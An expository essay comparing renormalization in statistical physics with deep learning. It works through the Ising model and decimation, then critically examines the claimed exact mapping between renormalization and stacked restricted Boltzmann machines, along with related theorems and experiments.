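# Renormalization and deep learning: what the comparison says about which abstractions learners keep

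## How renormalization simplifies a description step by step

Renormalization is a procedure in theoretical physics for working out how the description of a system changes with the scale at which it is viewed. Physicists start with a model that has many small parts, replace groups of parts with single summary variables, calculate how those variables interact, and repeat the process. Deep learning is a family of machine-learning methods that pass data through a sequence of layers, whose settings are adjusted by training on examples. Both procedures work in steps, and both can reduce fine detail to a smaller number of summaries. Since the early 2010s, physicists and machine-learning researchers have asked how far the resemblance goes, and their answers range from an exact mathematical correspondence to a loose analogy. The argument requires only a little physics, and a simple model of a magnet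 supplies nearly all of it.

### The Ising model

The Ising model is a lattice, a regular grid of sites, with a spin at each site. A spin is a variable with two values, +1 (up) and −1 (down); de Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng (2020), in *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?*, describe it as a microscopic bar magnet. Neighbouring spins tend to align. The model expresses this tendency through its Hamiltonian, the function that assigns an energy to every arrangement of spins. For spins in a single row,

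H = −J (s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + s₃s₄ + …)

Each product equals +1 when two neighbours agree and −1 when they disagree, so agreement lowers the energy. J is a coupling, a number that sets the strength of the interaction.

An arrangement's energy H determines its probability, which is proportional to e^(−H) when the temperature is set to one. Mehta and Schwab (2014) use this convention in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*. It loses no generality, because temperature enters the model only by dividing the coupling J, so a hot magnet is mathematically the same as a weakly coupled one. At J = 0 every arrangement is equally probable and each spin behaves like a fair coin. At J = 1 two neighbours in a long row agree about 88 per cent of the time.

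A row of a hundred spins has about 10³⁰ arrangements. Physicists want a few observables, the quantities a description has to predict, rather than the probability of every arrangement. Examples are how strongly the whole magnet is magnetized and how closely two distant spins agree. The correlation between two spins usually fades exponentially with distance, over a scale called the correlation length. Renormalization is a way to calculate such large-scale quantities without keeping all the small-scale detail.

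### One step, worked in full

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) divides a renormalization step into two parts. The first, coarse-graining, eliminates the finest variables by averaging or summing over them, which leaves a description with fewer variables. The second, rescaling, expresses the result in new units so that it can be compared with the original description.

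The best-known way to coarse-grain a magnet is the block spin, which Leo Kadanoff proposed in 1966. This method divides the lattice into blocks, such as three-by-three squares of spins, and replaces each block with a single spin that points the way the majority of the old ones did. *In memory of Leo P. Kadanoff* (Wegner, 2016) credits this construction with laying the basis for the general theory that Kenneth Wilson then built. Kadanoff argued from physical plausibility, though, and could not calculate the new couplings from the old. For a single row of spins, a simpler rule called decimation, which removes every second spin, allows an exact calculation.

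Take three neighbours s₁, s₂ and s₃, and sum over the two possible values of the middle one. The middle spin interacts only with the two beside it, so the sum is

e^(J(s₁+s₃)) + e^(−J(s₁+s₃))

If s₁ and s₃ agree, this comes to e^(2J) + e^(−2J); if they disagree, it comes to 2. At J = 1 the two values are 7.52 and 2. The outer spins had no direct interaction before, and now agreement between them is 3.76 times as probable as disagreement. A plain Ising coupling J′ between s₁ and s₃ would produce a ratio of e^(2J′), and J′ = 0.66 gives exactly the ratio required. The row that remains is therefore another Ising model, with a weaker coupling. Singh and Singh (2024), in *Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains*, carry the same algebra through for any J and arrive at a compact rule:

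tanh J′ = (tanh J)²

In a long row, the correlation between neighbouring spins is tanh J. Correlations multiply along the row, so spins two places apart have correlation (tanh J)². Decimation makes those spins neighbours but leaves the statistics of the surviving spins unchanged, because the new coupling accounts for the influence that the removed spins used to transmit.

Rescaling finishes the step. The survivors stand two of the old lattice spacings apart, and one declares this distance to be the new unit of length, so that, as *Introduction to renormalization* describes it, the renormalized lattice looks like the original. One can then apply the same rule again. Starting at J = 1:

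| Steps taken | Distance between surviving neighbours, in original spacings | Coupling J | How often neighbours agree | Correlation length, in current spacings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 88% | 3.7 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.66 | 79% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.35 | 67% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.11 | 56% | 0.5 |

The coupling's path from 1 through 0.66, 0.35 and 0.11 towards zero is called the renormalization group flow, or RG flow. Zero is a fixed point, a value that the step leaves unchanged, because the square of zero is zero. The only other fixed point is an infinitely strong coupling. A very strong but finite coupling also falls towards zero, but it takes more steps. From J = 10, each step subtracts only about 0.35, so J takes about 26 steps to fall to 1, by which time one spin remains for every 67 million in the original row. Any row with a finite coupling therefore looks disordered at a large enough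 scale, which is why a one-dimensional Ising magnet has no phase transition at any temperature above absolute zero.

The name "renormalization group" is a misnomer. Every operation in a mathematical group has an inverse, but coarse-graining has none, because the remaining spins do not determine which way the removed ones pointed. The textbook *From Qubit to Qubit* (2026) therefore calls the procedure a semigroup.

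### Which couplings grow and which shrink

The single row is unusual because one number describes it at every scale. On a square lattice, summing over some of the spins creates interactions that the original Hamiltonian did not contain, such as those between second neighbours, among groups of four, and so on without limit. Each step therefore turns a list of couplings K into a new list K′. Efrati, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Real Space Renormalization in Statistical Mechanics*, write this as K′ = R(K), where R is the renormalization step, and define a fixed point as a list that R leaves unchanged. For most systems nobody can compute R exactly, and much of the skill in the field is in approximating it.

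In two dimensions, there is also a fixed point between order and disorder. Under coarse-graining, a square lattice with only nearest-neighbour interactions flows towards complete disorder if its coupling is below about 0.44, and towards complete order if its coupling is above that value. Exactly at the dividing value, the magnet is at its critical point. Correlations extend over all distances, the system has no characteristic length, and coarse-graining leads to the intermediate fixed point, where the pattern of spins looks statistically the same at every magnification.

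Close to a fixed point the flow becomes easy to describe. For small deviations one can replace R by a linear approximation, much as one replaces a curve by its tangent, and look for combinations of couplings that do not mix with each other. Each step multiplies such a combination by a constant factor

b^y

where b is the factor by which the lattice spacing grows and y is an exponent belonging to that combination. The factor has to be a power of b, as Efrati and colleagues note, because a step that doubles the spacing followed by one that triples it must have the same effect as a single step that multiplies it by six.

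Small differences in y produce large differences in outcome over many steps. With b = 2, ten steps multiply a deviation with y = 1 by 2¹⁰, about a thousand, and divide one with y = −2 by 2²⁰, about a million. If both started at 0.001, the first is now of order 1, too large for the linear approximation to hold, and the second is about a billionth. Physicists call a coupling relevant if it grows under coarse-graining (y above zero), irrelevant if it shrinks (y below zero), and marginal if it stays about the same (y equal to zero), in which case only a more exact calculation can show what happens to it. These are technical terms, and an irrelevant coupling may still matter a great deal to somebody who cares about what happens between two adjacent atoms.

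Lars Onsager's exact solution of 1944 yields the exponents for the two-dimensional Ising model. *From Qubit to Qubit* lists two relevant directions at the critical fixed point: the distance of the temperature from its critical value, with y = 1, and an external magnetic field, with y = 15/8. Ten doublings of the length scale magnify the field more than 400,000 times. The second-neighbour and four-spin couplings that coarse-graining generates are irrelevant and die away. The textbook stresses that establishing this takes a calculation, and that inspecting the Hamiltonian or arguing that averaging over blocks washes out short-range structure is not enough. The classification also belongs to a particular fixed point, since the same coupling can be relevant near one and irrelevant near another.

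Renormalization explains universality, the fact that systems with different small-scale make-up can share the same large-scale behaviour. If two magnets differ only in irrelevant couplings, coarse-graining shrinks the differences, and both flow to the same fixed point. For example, the correlation length of the Ising model grows in inverse proportion to the distance from the critical temperature on both square and triangular lattices, and adding second-neighbour interactions does not change this. The critical temperature itself differs between the two lattices. Universality therefore covers certain quantities, chiefly exponents such as the one that describes this growth, while others depend on the details. It holds for real materials as different as magnets and fluids.

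### Layers, representations and Boltzmann machines

A neural network consists of units arranged in successive layers, and each unit holds a number. Usually, a unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer below and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. Training adjusts the weights. The list of numbers a layer holds for a given input is its representation of that input. For example, the bottom layer might hold the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and each layer above holds a different description of the same photograph.

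Much of the early comparison with renormalization concerns a particular kind of network, the restricted Boltzmann machine, or RBM. Its ancestor, the Boltzmann machine, came out of statistical physics; Nobel Prize Outreach's *Geoffrey Hinton* dates Hinton's work on it to 1983–1985. *Unsupervised and probabilistic learning with Contrastive Local Learning Networks* (2025) describes a Boltzmann machine as an Ising model with learnable couplings, and that is nearly a full definition. An RBM has two layers of two-valued units: visible units v, which hold the data, and hidden units h, which summarize them. "Restricted" means that units within a layer do not interact, as *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) explains. Every visible unit interacts with every hidden one, and the energy is

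E(v, h) = −Σ vᵢWᵢⱼhⱼ − Σ cᵢvᵢ − Σ bⱼhⱼ

with W for the weights and b and c for biases, which tilt single units towards up or down. A joint state of the two layers has probability proportional to e^(−E), exactly as in a magnet.

A hidden unit in an RBM can behave much like a block spin. Given the visible units, it points up with probability ½(1 + tanh x), where x is the weighted sum of the visible units plus the hidden unit's bias. Suppose one hidden unit has weight 1 to each of four visible spins in a two-by-two square, weight 0 to all the others, and no bias. If all four spins point up, the hidden unit points up with probability 0.9997; if three do, 0.98; if two do, 0.5. The unit takes a slightly noisy majority vote, so an RBM can carry out Kadanoff's rule. A trained RBM may not do so, because training sets the weights and nothing in the training requires them to form blocks.

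Training aims to make the probability distribution that the machine produces over its visible units, after summing over its hidden units, match the distribution of the data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the mismatch and is zero only when the two distributions coincide. In practice, an algorithm raises the weight between two units when they agree more often with data present than in the machine's own samples, and lowers it when they agree less often. De Mello Koch and colleagues point out that the exact calculation would require a sum over every possible state, which is infeasible for their networks of 100 to 1,024 visible units, so they, like others, use a sampling shortcut whose success nobody fully understands.

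Stacking these machines produces a deep network. After the first RBM is trained, its hidden units' responses to each data sample become the training data for a second RBM, whose hidden units supply the data for a third. *Thermodynamic Regulation of Finite-Time Gibbs Training in Energy-Based Models* (2026) traces this layer-by-layer training to work on deep belief networks in 2006. Most later networks train all their layers together instead, so results about stacked RBMs may not apply to deep learning in general.

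### Why anyone thought of comparing them

In the usual picture of an image-recognition network, the lower layers detect edges, the middle layers combine edges into parts such as an eye or a wheel, and the upper layers combine parts into objects. In the comparison with a magnet, edges correspond to small blocks of spins, parts to blocks of those blocks, and objects to larger blocks still. Mehta and Schwab start from the intuition that successive layers learn more abstract features and play down what is irrelevant, as successive renormalization steps do. De Mello Koch and colleagues add that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, much as neighbouring spins tend to align, which is a reason to think that a result about magnets might carry over to pictures.

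The comparison with deep networks is already imperfect in several ways. Renormalization repeats one step chosen by a physicist, whereas each layer of a network has its own weights. Coarse-graining by definition reduces the number of variables, yet Mehta and Schwab acknowledge that hidden layers often have more units than the layer below them. They also observe that when a network learns to classify, what counts as relevant depends on the task. In a magnet, it depends on the flow. Following the flow to a fixed point can also destroy everything of interest. The row of spins above ends as independent coin tosses, and Greenspan and colleagues expect endless coarse-graining of a network to end in similar noise, so they would stop at the scale where one measures the network's performance or behaviour.

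### Three things under one name

The phrase "renormalization group in deep learning" may refer to any of three projects, and evidence for one is seldom evidence for another.

In the version closest to the intuition about edges and objects, the network coarse-grains its data. The spins are the pixels or other inputs, and moving up one layer corresponds to a renormalization step. Mehta and Schwab's claim of an exact mapping concerns this version, as does a recent theorem by Gong and Xia (2026). In *Interpreting FCDNNs via RG on Exponential Family*, they prove that when a fully connected network (one in which every unit receives input from the whole layer below) reaches its optimal parameters, the numbers that characterize its feature layer's output equal the renormalization fixed points of the input data. The proof covers one class of probability distributions and assumes that training has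 reached the optimum, which is not guaranteed for large networks. Gong and Xia present it as preparation for work on real-world data.

Other researchers coarse-grain the network itself, grouping neurons, weights or the functions it computes. The data enter only through their effect on these. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) merges 500 neurons into 250 blocks and fits how two summary couplings change. Its aim is to describe grokking, the delayed jump in which a network that has long since fitted its training examples begins to handle new ones correctly. It adapts the standard blocking and tracking of couplings but leaves out the rescaling. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) makes a looser comparison, proposing that the effective number of parameters seems to fall late in training, as it does when a physicist coarse-grains. *Renormalization group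 for deep neural networks* (2025) is more formal and treats the outputs of trained networks as physical fields, quantities with a value at every point. The interactions in such a theory are not local, which, together with other peculiarities of networks, leaves the usual scaling exponent without a clear definition. Greenspan and colleagues would allow data, weights and activations all to be coarse-grained, and they explicitly do not claim that modern networks are renormalizable in the strict sense of field theory.

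The remaining project uses neural networks to do physics. Designing a coarse-graining rule by hand takes insight into the system, as *Application of deep neural networks for computing the renormalization group flow* (2025) illustrates with the antiferromagnet, a material in which neighbouring spins prefer to point in opposite directions. A majority vote is useless there because a perfectly ordered block of four has two up spins and two down, so the vote ties. A physicist can adapt the rule, but only by knowing about the alternating pattern beforehand. The paper proposes a network that learns the rule from sampled configurations and produces the flow diagram, with its fixed points and exponents. *Symmetry and Generalisation in Neural Approximations of Renormalisation Transformations* (2025) also trains networks to approximate a renormalization step, and finds a tension between building the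 right symmetries into a network and leaving it flexible enough to learn. These results show that networks can learn to coarse-grain when trained to do so. A network trained to label photographs has a different task, so finding out what its layers do with fine detail requires examining them directly.

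## The claimed exact mapping between renormalization and stacked Boltzmann machines

Mehta and Schwab's 2014 paper makes the strongest claim in this literature, announcing in its title an exact mapping between a form of renormalization and deep learning. Carrasquilla's review, *Machine Learning for Quantum Matter* (2020), calls the paper very influential, and some later work treated its conclusion as settled. *Quantum fields as deep learning* (2017), for instance, briefly reviews "the equivalence between RG and RBM" and builds on it. The derivation takes a few lines of algebra, which are sound but prove less than the title suggests.

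Bény (2013), in *Deep learning and the renormalization group*, had already compared depth in a network with scale in a physical system. He started from the multiscale entanglement renormalization ansatz (MERA), which physicists use to describe quantum states of many particles layer by layer. He replaced its quantum ingredients with ordinary probabilities to get a learning algorithm. The algorithm runs renormalization backwards, starting with a few coarse variables and adding finer ones. Each layer can create correlations at only one scale. If short-range correlations fully determine the distribution, as physicists commonly assume, the algorithm can calculate the probabilities it needs without sampling.

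Bény also said where the comparison fails. A magnet's Hamiltonian is local, meaning it is a sum of terms that each involve a few neighbouring sites. Photographs are probably not generated by a local Hamiltonian, so their large-scale structure need not follow from their small-scale structure. He therefore claimed a resemblance and a usable algorithm, not the exact mapping that Mehta and Schwab claimed.

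### Kadanoff's variational scheme

Mehta and Schwab's mapping concerns a kind of renormalization that Kadanoff developed in the 1970s for cases where nobody can do the required sums exactly. An arrangement v of the original spins has energy H(v) and probability e^(−H(v))/Z, where the partition function Z is the sum of e^(−H) over all arrangements. The free energy is F = −log Z. Physicists care about it mainly because its derivatives are the quantities they measure. For example, the magnetization is, apart from a sign, the derivative of the free energy with respect to an external magnetic field.

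The scheme introduces a smaller set of new spins, h, and a function T(v,h) that couples them to the old ones. T contains adjustable parameters. Summing over the old spins leaves a Hamiltonian for the new ones:

e^(−H_RG(h)) = Σ_v e^(T(v,h) − H(v))

The factor e^T is the weight the scheme gives to the new arrangement h when the old arrangement is v. Decimation is a special case, in which e^T equals 1 if every new spin has the same value as the old spin it stands for, and 0 otherwise. The sum over v then runs only over the spins decimation removes, as it did for the single row.

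An exact transformation also has to satisfy the trace condition:

Σ_h e^(T(v,h)) = 1 for every v

Physicists use "trace" to mean a sum over all the states of some variables. If the condition holds, the weights for any given v add up to one, so e^T is the conditional probability P(h|v). Adding the new spins then doesn't change the probability of any old arrangement, and the old and new descriptions have the same free energy. Chung and Kao (2020), in *Neural Monte Carlo Renormalization Group*, call the condition indispensable. Physicists obtain critical exponents, such as the Ising model's y = 1 and y = 15/8, from a scaling relation that depends on this invariance of the free energy.

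Accounts differ on how Kadanoff's scheme uses its adjustable parameters. According to Mehta and Schwab, no choice of parameters satisfies the trace condition in general, so physicists choose the ones that make the free energies of the old and new systems as close as possible. In Chung and Kao's description of the original 1976 procedure, T satisfies the trace condition whatever the parameters are, and physicists adjust the parameters to improve a bound on an approximate free energy.

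### Setting T equal to −E + H

A restricted Boltzmann machine also couples two sets of spins, through its energy E(v,h), and the probability of a joint state is proportional to e^(−E). Mehta and Schwab connect the machine to Kadanoff's scheme with a single equation:

T(v,h) = −E(v,h) + H(v)

Here H is the Hamiltonian that describes the data. For a set of pictures, it is the function that makes e^(−H(v)) proportional to the probability of picture v. Substituting this T into the definition of the coarse-grained Hamiltonian makes H cancel:

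e^(−H_RG(h)) = Σ_v e^(−E(v,h))

The right-hand side is, up to a normalizing constant, the machine's probability of the hidden arrangement h. The renormalized spins and the hidden units therefore have the same Hamiltonian, which completes the proof.

Mehta and Schwab defined T to make the result hold. Because H has cancelled, the equation is true for any data and any weights, so a machine with random weights satisfies it just as a trained one does. They remark that the correspondence does not depend on the form of the energy function and "holds for any Boltzmann Machine", which includes machines with connections inside a layer.

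The data come back in through the trace condition. With Mehta and Schwab's T, the sum over the hidden units is

Σ_h e^(T(v,h)) = e^(H(v) − H_RBM(v))

where H_RBM(v) is the Hamiltonian of the distribution that the machine itself produces over its visible units. The right-hand side equals one for every v only if the two Hamiltonians coincide, which means that the machine reproduces the data distribution exactly. Mehta and Schwab say this too, and add that only in this case is e^T the conditional probability of the hidden units given the visible ones. Chung and Kao point out a small gap: a perfect fit guarantees that the sum is the same number for every v, but the number need not be one. This does little harm, because adding a constant to H closes the gap and changes no probability.

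The main difficulty is getting a perfect fit. Mehta and Schwab note that an RBM with fewer than 2^N hidden units cannot match every distribution over N visible units. A machine that coarse-grains has fewer than N hidden units. It may still match particular distributions exactly, but in practice the fit is likely to be approximate.

Once the fit is approximate, training and Kadanoff's scheme no longer optimize the same thing, although both are called variational. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions, while Kadanoff's scheme works on free energies. Mehta and Schwab acknowledge that these are distinct approximations. Chung and Kao go further and argue that matching the distributions already fixes all the weights, leaving none to improve a bound on the free energy.

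In a stack, the second machine trains on samples of h drawn from P(h|v), with v taken from the real data. Mehta and Schwab's H_RG describes the distribution of h when the first machine generates v itself. These two distributions of h match if the first machine fits the data perfectly, but otherwise they generally differ. A stack of imperfect machines therefore does not pass on exactly the renormalized distribution that the mapping assigns to each layer.

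Mehta and Schwab do give an exact example, a network built by hand for the one-dimensional Ising model. They arrange two neighbouring layers so that their spins alternate along a single row, with weight J between adjacent spins. Summing over the lower layer is then equivalent to decimation, and it leaves the spins of the upper layer with the weaker coupling that the decimation rule gives. Further layers repeat the construction with the new coupling. This shows that a stack of Boltzmann machines can represent a renormalization flow. However, they did not train the network, and they concede that half of the visible spins have no connection to the hidden layer, an important shortcoming because the network contains no information about those spins.

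### Equal free energies, different distributions

The first dispute was about equation 8 in the 2014 paper, which states that the old and new systems have equal free energies if and only if the trace condition holds. If that were true, any scheme that preserved the free energy would also preserve the distribution of the original spins. Henry Lin and Max Tegmark objected in a 2016 draft. The final version, *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2017), contains their counterexample and their answer to the reply it provoked.

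Their recipe takes any system x with Hamiltonian H(x), attaches a second system x′ of the same kind, and gives the pair the joint Hamiltonian

H(x) + H(x′) + K(x) + log Z̃

K can be any function that is not constant, and Z̃ is the sum of e^(−H(x)−K(x)) over x. In the simplest case, x is a single spin that is equally likely to point up or down, with H = 0 and a partition function of 2. Setting K(x) = −x makes Z̃ about 3.09. The partition function of the pair is still exactly 2, so the free energy has not changed, but x now points up 88 per cent of the time instead of 50.

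The construction also works when the Hamiltonian contains an external field. The partition functions then agree at every value of the field, so the derivatives of the free energy do too. Lin and colleagues concluded that a renormalization scheme can be exact for calculating macroscopic quantities and still fail to learn the distribution of the microscopic variables, which an unsupervised RBM is supposed to learn.

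Schwab and Mehta replied in September 2016 with *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"*. They agreed that preserving the free energy is not enough to preserve the distribution and said they had never claimed otherwise. They cited a 1976 paper by Kadanoff and his collaborators, which had warned that a good approximation to the free energy does not guarantee good derivatives. They argued that variational renormalization requires the stronger trace condition, which does preserve the original distribution. They also admitted that equation 8 was wrong as printed and called it a typo. The trace condition implies equal free energies, but the converse does not hold.

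In the coin counterexample, the sum of e^T over x′ is 1.76 when x points up and 0.24 when it points down. These values average to one over the original distribution, which is enough to keep the free energy unchanged. But the trace condition requires the sum to equal one for each value of x. Schwab and Mehta were therefore right that the counterexample violates their condition and leaves the algebra of the mapping intact.

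But if exact renormalization means satisfying the trace condition, as this defence holds, then the mapping gives an exact renormalization only when the machine fits its data perfectly. Lin and colleagues also objected that this use of "exact" is stricter than is usual in statistical physics, where the word commonly refers to matching partition functions. They pointed out that the variational step still minimizes the mismatch between partition functions, rather than the degree to which T violates the trace condition.

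### Why the trace condition does not pick out a good summary

Lin and colleagues' second objection is more damaging. Even if one grants the trace condition, any two systems that do not interact satisfy it trivially. They wrote that, by this standard, one could call a cat in a thermal bath a renormalized dog, as long as the cat and the dog do not interact.

De Mello Koch and colleagues described the same weakness in 2020. The 2014 argument compares the two procedures through their marginal distributions, those of v alone and h alone. Matching these would prove an equivalence only if they determined the joint distribution of v and h, and they do not. The product of the two marginals, for example, is a joint distribution that satisfies all the same equations but has no correlation between the layers. The hidden spins would then carry no information about the visible ones, so this would not be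 coarse-graining. De Mello Koch and colleagues concluded that the argument shows only that aspects of an RBM's learning are consistent with the structure of renormalization, although they still found the possible connection worth pursuing.

A well-trained RBM would not produce this product from the spins of a magnet. The visible units of an RBM have no connections with one another, so any correlation between them has to pass through the hidden units. If the hidden units were independent of the visible ones, the visible units would also be independent of each other, and the machine would fit the magnet badly. But the objection applies fully to the claim that the mapping holds for any Boltzmann machine. A machine with connections among its visible units can use them to fit the data perfectly while its hidden units remain disconnected from the visible ones. Such a machine satisfies the trace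 condition and every equation in the proof, even though its hidden units don't summarize the data.

The smallest useful example has two visible spins, v₁ and v₂, and one hidden spin h. Let the conditional probability be

P(h|v) = e^(wh(v₁+v₂)) / (e^(w(v₁+v₂)) + e^(−w(v₁+v₂)))

The denominator is the sum of the numerator's values for h = +1 and h = −1, so the two probabilities always sum to one. The trace condition therefore holds for every value of the weight w. At w = 1, if both visible spins point up, h points up with probability 0.98, which makes it a reasonable summary of the pair. At w = 0, h is equally likely to point up or down whatever the visible spins are, and the trace condition still holds exactly.

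Mutual information quantifies the difference. It is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose the two visible spins are an Ising pair with coupling J = 1. They then agree 88 per cent of the time, and the pair contains 1.53 bits of information.

| Weight w | Chance that h is up when both visible spins are up | Chance that h is up when they disagree | Information h keeps about the pair, in bits | How often the visible spins agree in an RBM with this weight |
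|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 50% | 0.42 | 61% |
| 1 | 98% | 50% | 0.77 | 79% |
| 1.34 | 99.5% | 50% | 0.84 | 88% |
| Very large | 100% | 50% | 0.88 | 100% |

On its own, h is up half the time in every row, so the renormalized Hamiltonian of this single spin is the same whether h follows the visible pair closely or ignores it. We therefore can't use an equation for the distribution of h alone to tell whether h summarizes the pair well.

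Chung and Kao point out that, for any number of spins, the trace condition holds for every set of weights if the coarse-graining rule is an RBM's conditional probability P(h|v) instead of Mehta and Schwab's e^(−E+H). Each set therefore defines a legitimate renormalization step, and the choice among them is arbitrary as far as renormalization is concerned. *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory* (2018), by Lenggenhager and colleagues, uses the same form of rule. There too the parameters define the renormalization rule, so some further criterion has to select them.

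Training supplies one such criterion. The last column of the table gives the distribution that an RBM with energy E = −wh(v₁+v₂) produces over its visible spins. It matches the data at w = 1.34, and also at w = −1.34, where the hidden spin points the opposite way. Up to that reversal and the harmless constant, Mehta and Schwab's version of the trace condition holds only at this weight. Fitting the data therefore selects one rule from infinitely many legitimate ones. Here the rule is a good one, since it keeps 0.84 bits and no weight could keep more than 0.88. But an example with only two visible spins has no distances, so it can't show whether each hidden unit in a large lattice would summarize a compact block, and the requirement to fit the data does not specify this.

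Chung and Kao tried this criterion on a 32-by-32 Ising lattice at its critical point. They trained an RBM on 10,000 samples and used its conditional probabilities to coarse-grain the lattice. With weights covering an 8-by-8 patch, the first step gave a temperature exponent of 1.000 ± 0.002. The exact value is 1, and the majority rule gave 0.975. Patches of 2-by-2 and 4-by-4 spins did no better than the majority rule. For the magnetic-field exponent, whose exact value is 1.875, the trained rule did slightly worse than the majority rule, giving 1.894 compared with 1.880.

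This is decent evidence that fitting the data can select a useful renormalization rule for the Ising model. That conclusion does not follow from the 2014 mapping, because the mapping would have held equally well for weights that gave poor exponents. Chung and Kao had also built part of the physics into the machine by making every hidden unit apply the same pattern of weights at a different position on the lattice.

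### A theorem about training

Mehta and Schwab's proof covers only Boltzmann machines and does not involve training. Gong and Xia (2022), in *Interpreting Deep Learning by Establishing a Rigorous Corresponding Relationship with Renormalization Group*, tried to remove both limitations. They considered fully connected networks that take the one-dimensional Ising model as input, and they claimed to prove that training such a network is equivalent to renormalizing the row of spins. In their mapping, the steps of renormalization correspond to training time, whereas in Mehta and Schwab's they correspond to successive layers.

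The simplest version has N input spins and M output units. Each output unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and zero to ½. Gong and Xia assume that every weight's optimal value is zero. Training is meant to bring the network's outputs close to those of the optimal network, so the target is ½ at every output unit for every input. A penalty on large weights also pushes the weights toward zero. Training uses simulated annealing, which adds random noise and gradually reduces it. With a suitable schedule, the weights approach zero with probability tending to one, so the fully trained network gives the same output for every input.

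To connect this with renormalization, Gong and Xia define a coupling J_t for the network's outputs at training time t. They treat the outputs u₁, u₂, … as if they were spins in a row and require the partition function of the original row to equal

e^(N g(t)) × the average, over the random weights, of Σ_v e^(J_t (u₁u₂ + u₂u₃ + …))

The function g(t) is theirs to choose, provided that it is smooth and starts at zero. When the weights reach zero, every output equals ½, and the requirement becomes

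Z(J) = e^(N g) × 2^N × e^(J_t M/4)

Gong and Xia choose g so that the product of the first two factors on the right approaches Z(J). The last factor must then approach one, and J_t must approach zero. Zero is the fixed point of the coupling in the one-dimensional Ising model, and the theorem follows.

A different g would give a different limit. For example, setting g to zero everywhere also makes it smooth and zero at the start, but the same trained network's J_t then approaches about 1.74 for a long row with J = 1 and as many outputs as inputs. The theorem is true because it requires only that a suitable g exist, but the agreement with the fixed point comes from the choice of g and is not evidence about the network. In genuine decimation, the sum over the removed spins determines both the new coupling and the corresponding constant, so the constant cannot be chosen freely.

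Even if the coupling were measured independently, its reaching zero would prove little. At zero coupling, the spins behave like independent coin tosses, so any process that destroys correlations ends there, whether or not it passes through the couplings that decimation produces. Gong and Xia do not show that J_t follows the decimation rule, tanh J′ = (tanh J)², on the way to zero. They conclude that training achieves the same goal as renormalization, and that this explains how networks extract large-scale features from their input, but the network in their proof extracts no features, because its output does not depend on the input. A second theorem allows any number of hidden layers but still assumes that all the optimal parameters are zero, so it has the same problem.

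### What remains for experiment

Mehta and Schwab's mapping between RBMs and renormalization is correct. The conditional distribution of an RBM's hidden units can serve as a coarse-graining rule, and when the machine fits its data exactly, the hidden units follow the renormalized distribution under that rule. Physicists can use this in practice, as Chung and Kao did. But the mapping holds for useless rules as well as good ones, so we cannot use it to explain why deep learning works or predict what a trained layer will keep.

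De Mello Koch and colleagues propose examining instead the correlations between individual visible and hidden units, which the two marginal distributions do not determine. When a block-spin step replaces a patch of spins with their average, the new spin correlates most strongly with the old spins near its position, and the region of strong correlation grows with each further step. A network that coarse-grains in this way should show the same pattern, which can be measured. Mehta and Schwab trained a network on the two-dimensional Ising model and found that its hidden units came to depend on local blocks of spins. That result is evidence of this kind, and it bears more directly on what networks learn than their proof does.

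## Whether trained networks coarse-grain as renormalization does

Most experiments on this question train RBMs on samples of the two-dimensional Ising model, because physicists already know how that model behaves under coarse-graining. The RBMs usually learn to summarize compact blocks of spins, much as Kadanoff's rule does, but the statistics of their hidden layers mostly differ from those that renormalization produces.

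### Blocks that form during training

In their 2014 paper, Mehta and Schwab simulated a 40-by-40 lattice at J = 0.408, slightly on the disordered side of the critical point. They trained a stack of RBMs with 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units in successive layers, using 20,000 samples according to the main text and 40,000 according to the appendix. Any hidden unit could connect to any unit in the layer below. They multiplied the weight matrices of the layers in between to find which of the original spins each hidden unit depended on. After training, each hidden unit depended on a local block of spins. The blocks were about the same size within a layer and grew with depth. The 25 units at the top were enough to reconstruct the coarse features of individual samples.

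The growth with depth is less informative than it looks, because once the lowest layer's units cover small blocks, any unit that combines several of them covers a larger area. The compactness of the blocks is more interesting, but the training method may have contributed to it. Mehta and Schwab added a sparsity penalty, which pushes weights towards zero, and made it strong enough to prevent hidden units from connecting to everything below them. Taylor (2023) repeats the experiment in a bachelor's thesis, *A Deep Dive into the Connections Between the Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, and notes that some researchers think this penalty biases the result towards locality.

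The penalty cannot produce locality alone, because it does not depend on a spin's position. Shuffling the lattice sites in the same way in every sample would leave the penalty unchanged, and the network would learn the same weights in shuffled order. The penalty keeps the number of connections per hidden unit small. At J = 0.408 the correlation length in the data is about 7.5 lattice spacings, so a unit with few connections accounts for the most correlation by linking spins that are close together. The network has therefore learned from the samples which spins are neighbours, but this does not show that it has learned anything specific to renormalization.

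Blocks also formed when Chung and Kao trained without the penalty, starting from weights close to zero. Local features appeared after a few passes through the data and gathered towards the centre of the patch. Connections to more distant spins remained, but their strength fell off exponentially with distance.

### Layers compared with renormalization steps

De Mello Koch and colleagues carried out the test they had proposed, measuring the correlation between each hidden unit and each visible spin. They used 30,000 samples of a 32-by-32 lattice near its critical temperature. For renormalization, they averaged two-by-two blocks, which reduced 1,024 spins to 256 and then to 64. For the network, they trained a stack of RBMs with layers of the same three sizes. In both cases, a map of one hidden unit's correlations showed a bright patch on a dark background, and the maps looked very similar.

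To compare the patches numerically, they took pairs of visible spins, multiplied together a hidden unit's correlations with the two, and averaged the products over all pairs at a given distance. For both the network and the block spins, the average fell roughly linearly with distance and by a similar amount, though the network's curve had an offset that they could not explain. On a larger lattice, 48 by 48, the decline was clearer, but the curve rose slightly at the greatest distances, which suggests that some hidden units follow more than one patch. The measure is also fairly crude. When de Mello Koch and colleagues tried it on artificial maps, white noise gave no trend, but a checkerboard with squares half as wide as the lattice gave a curve much like that of renormalization.

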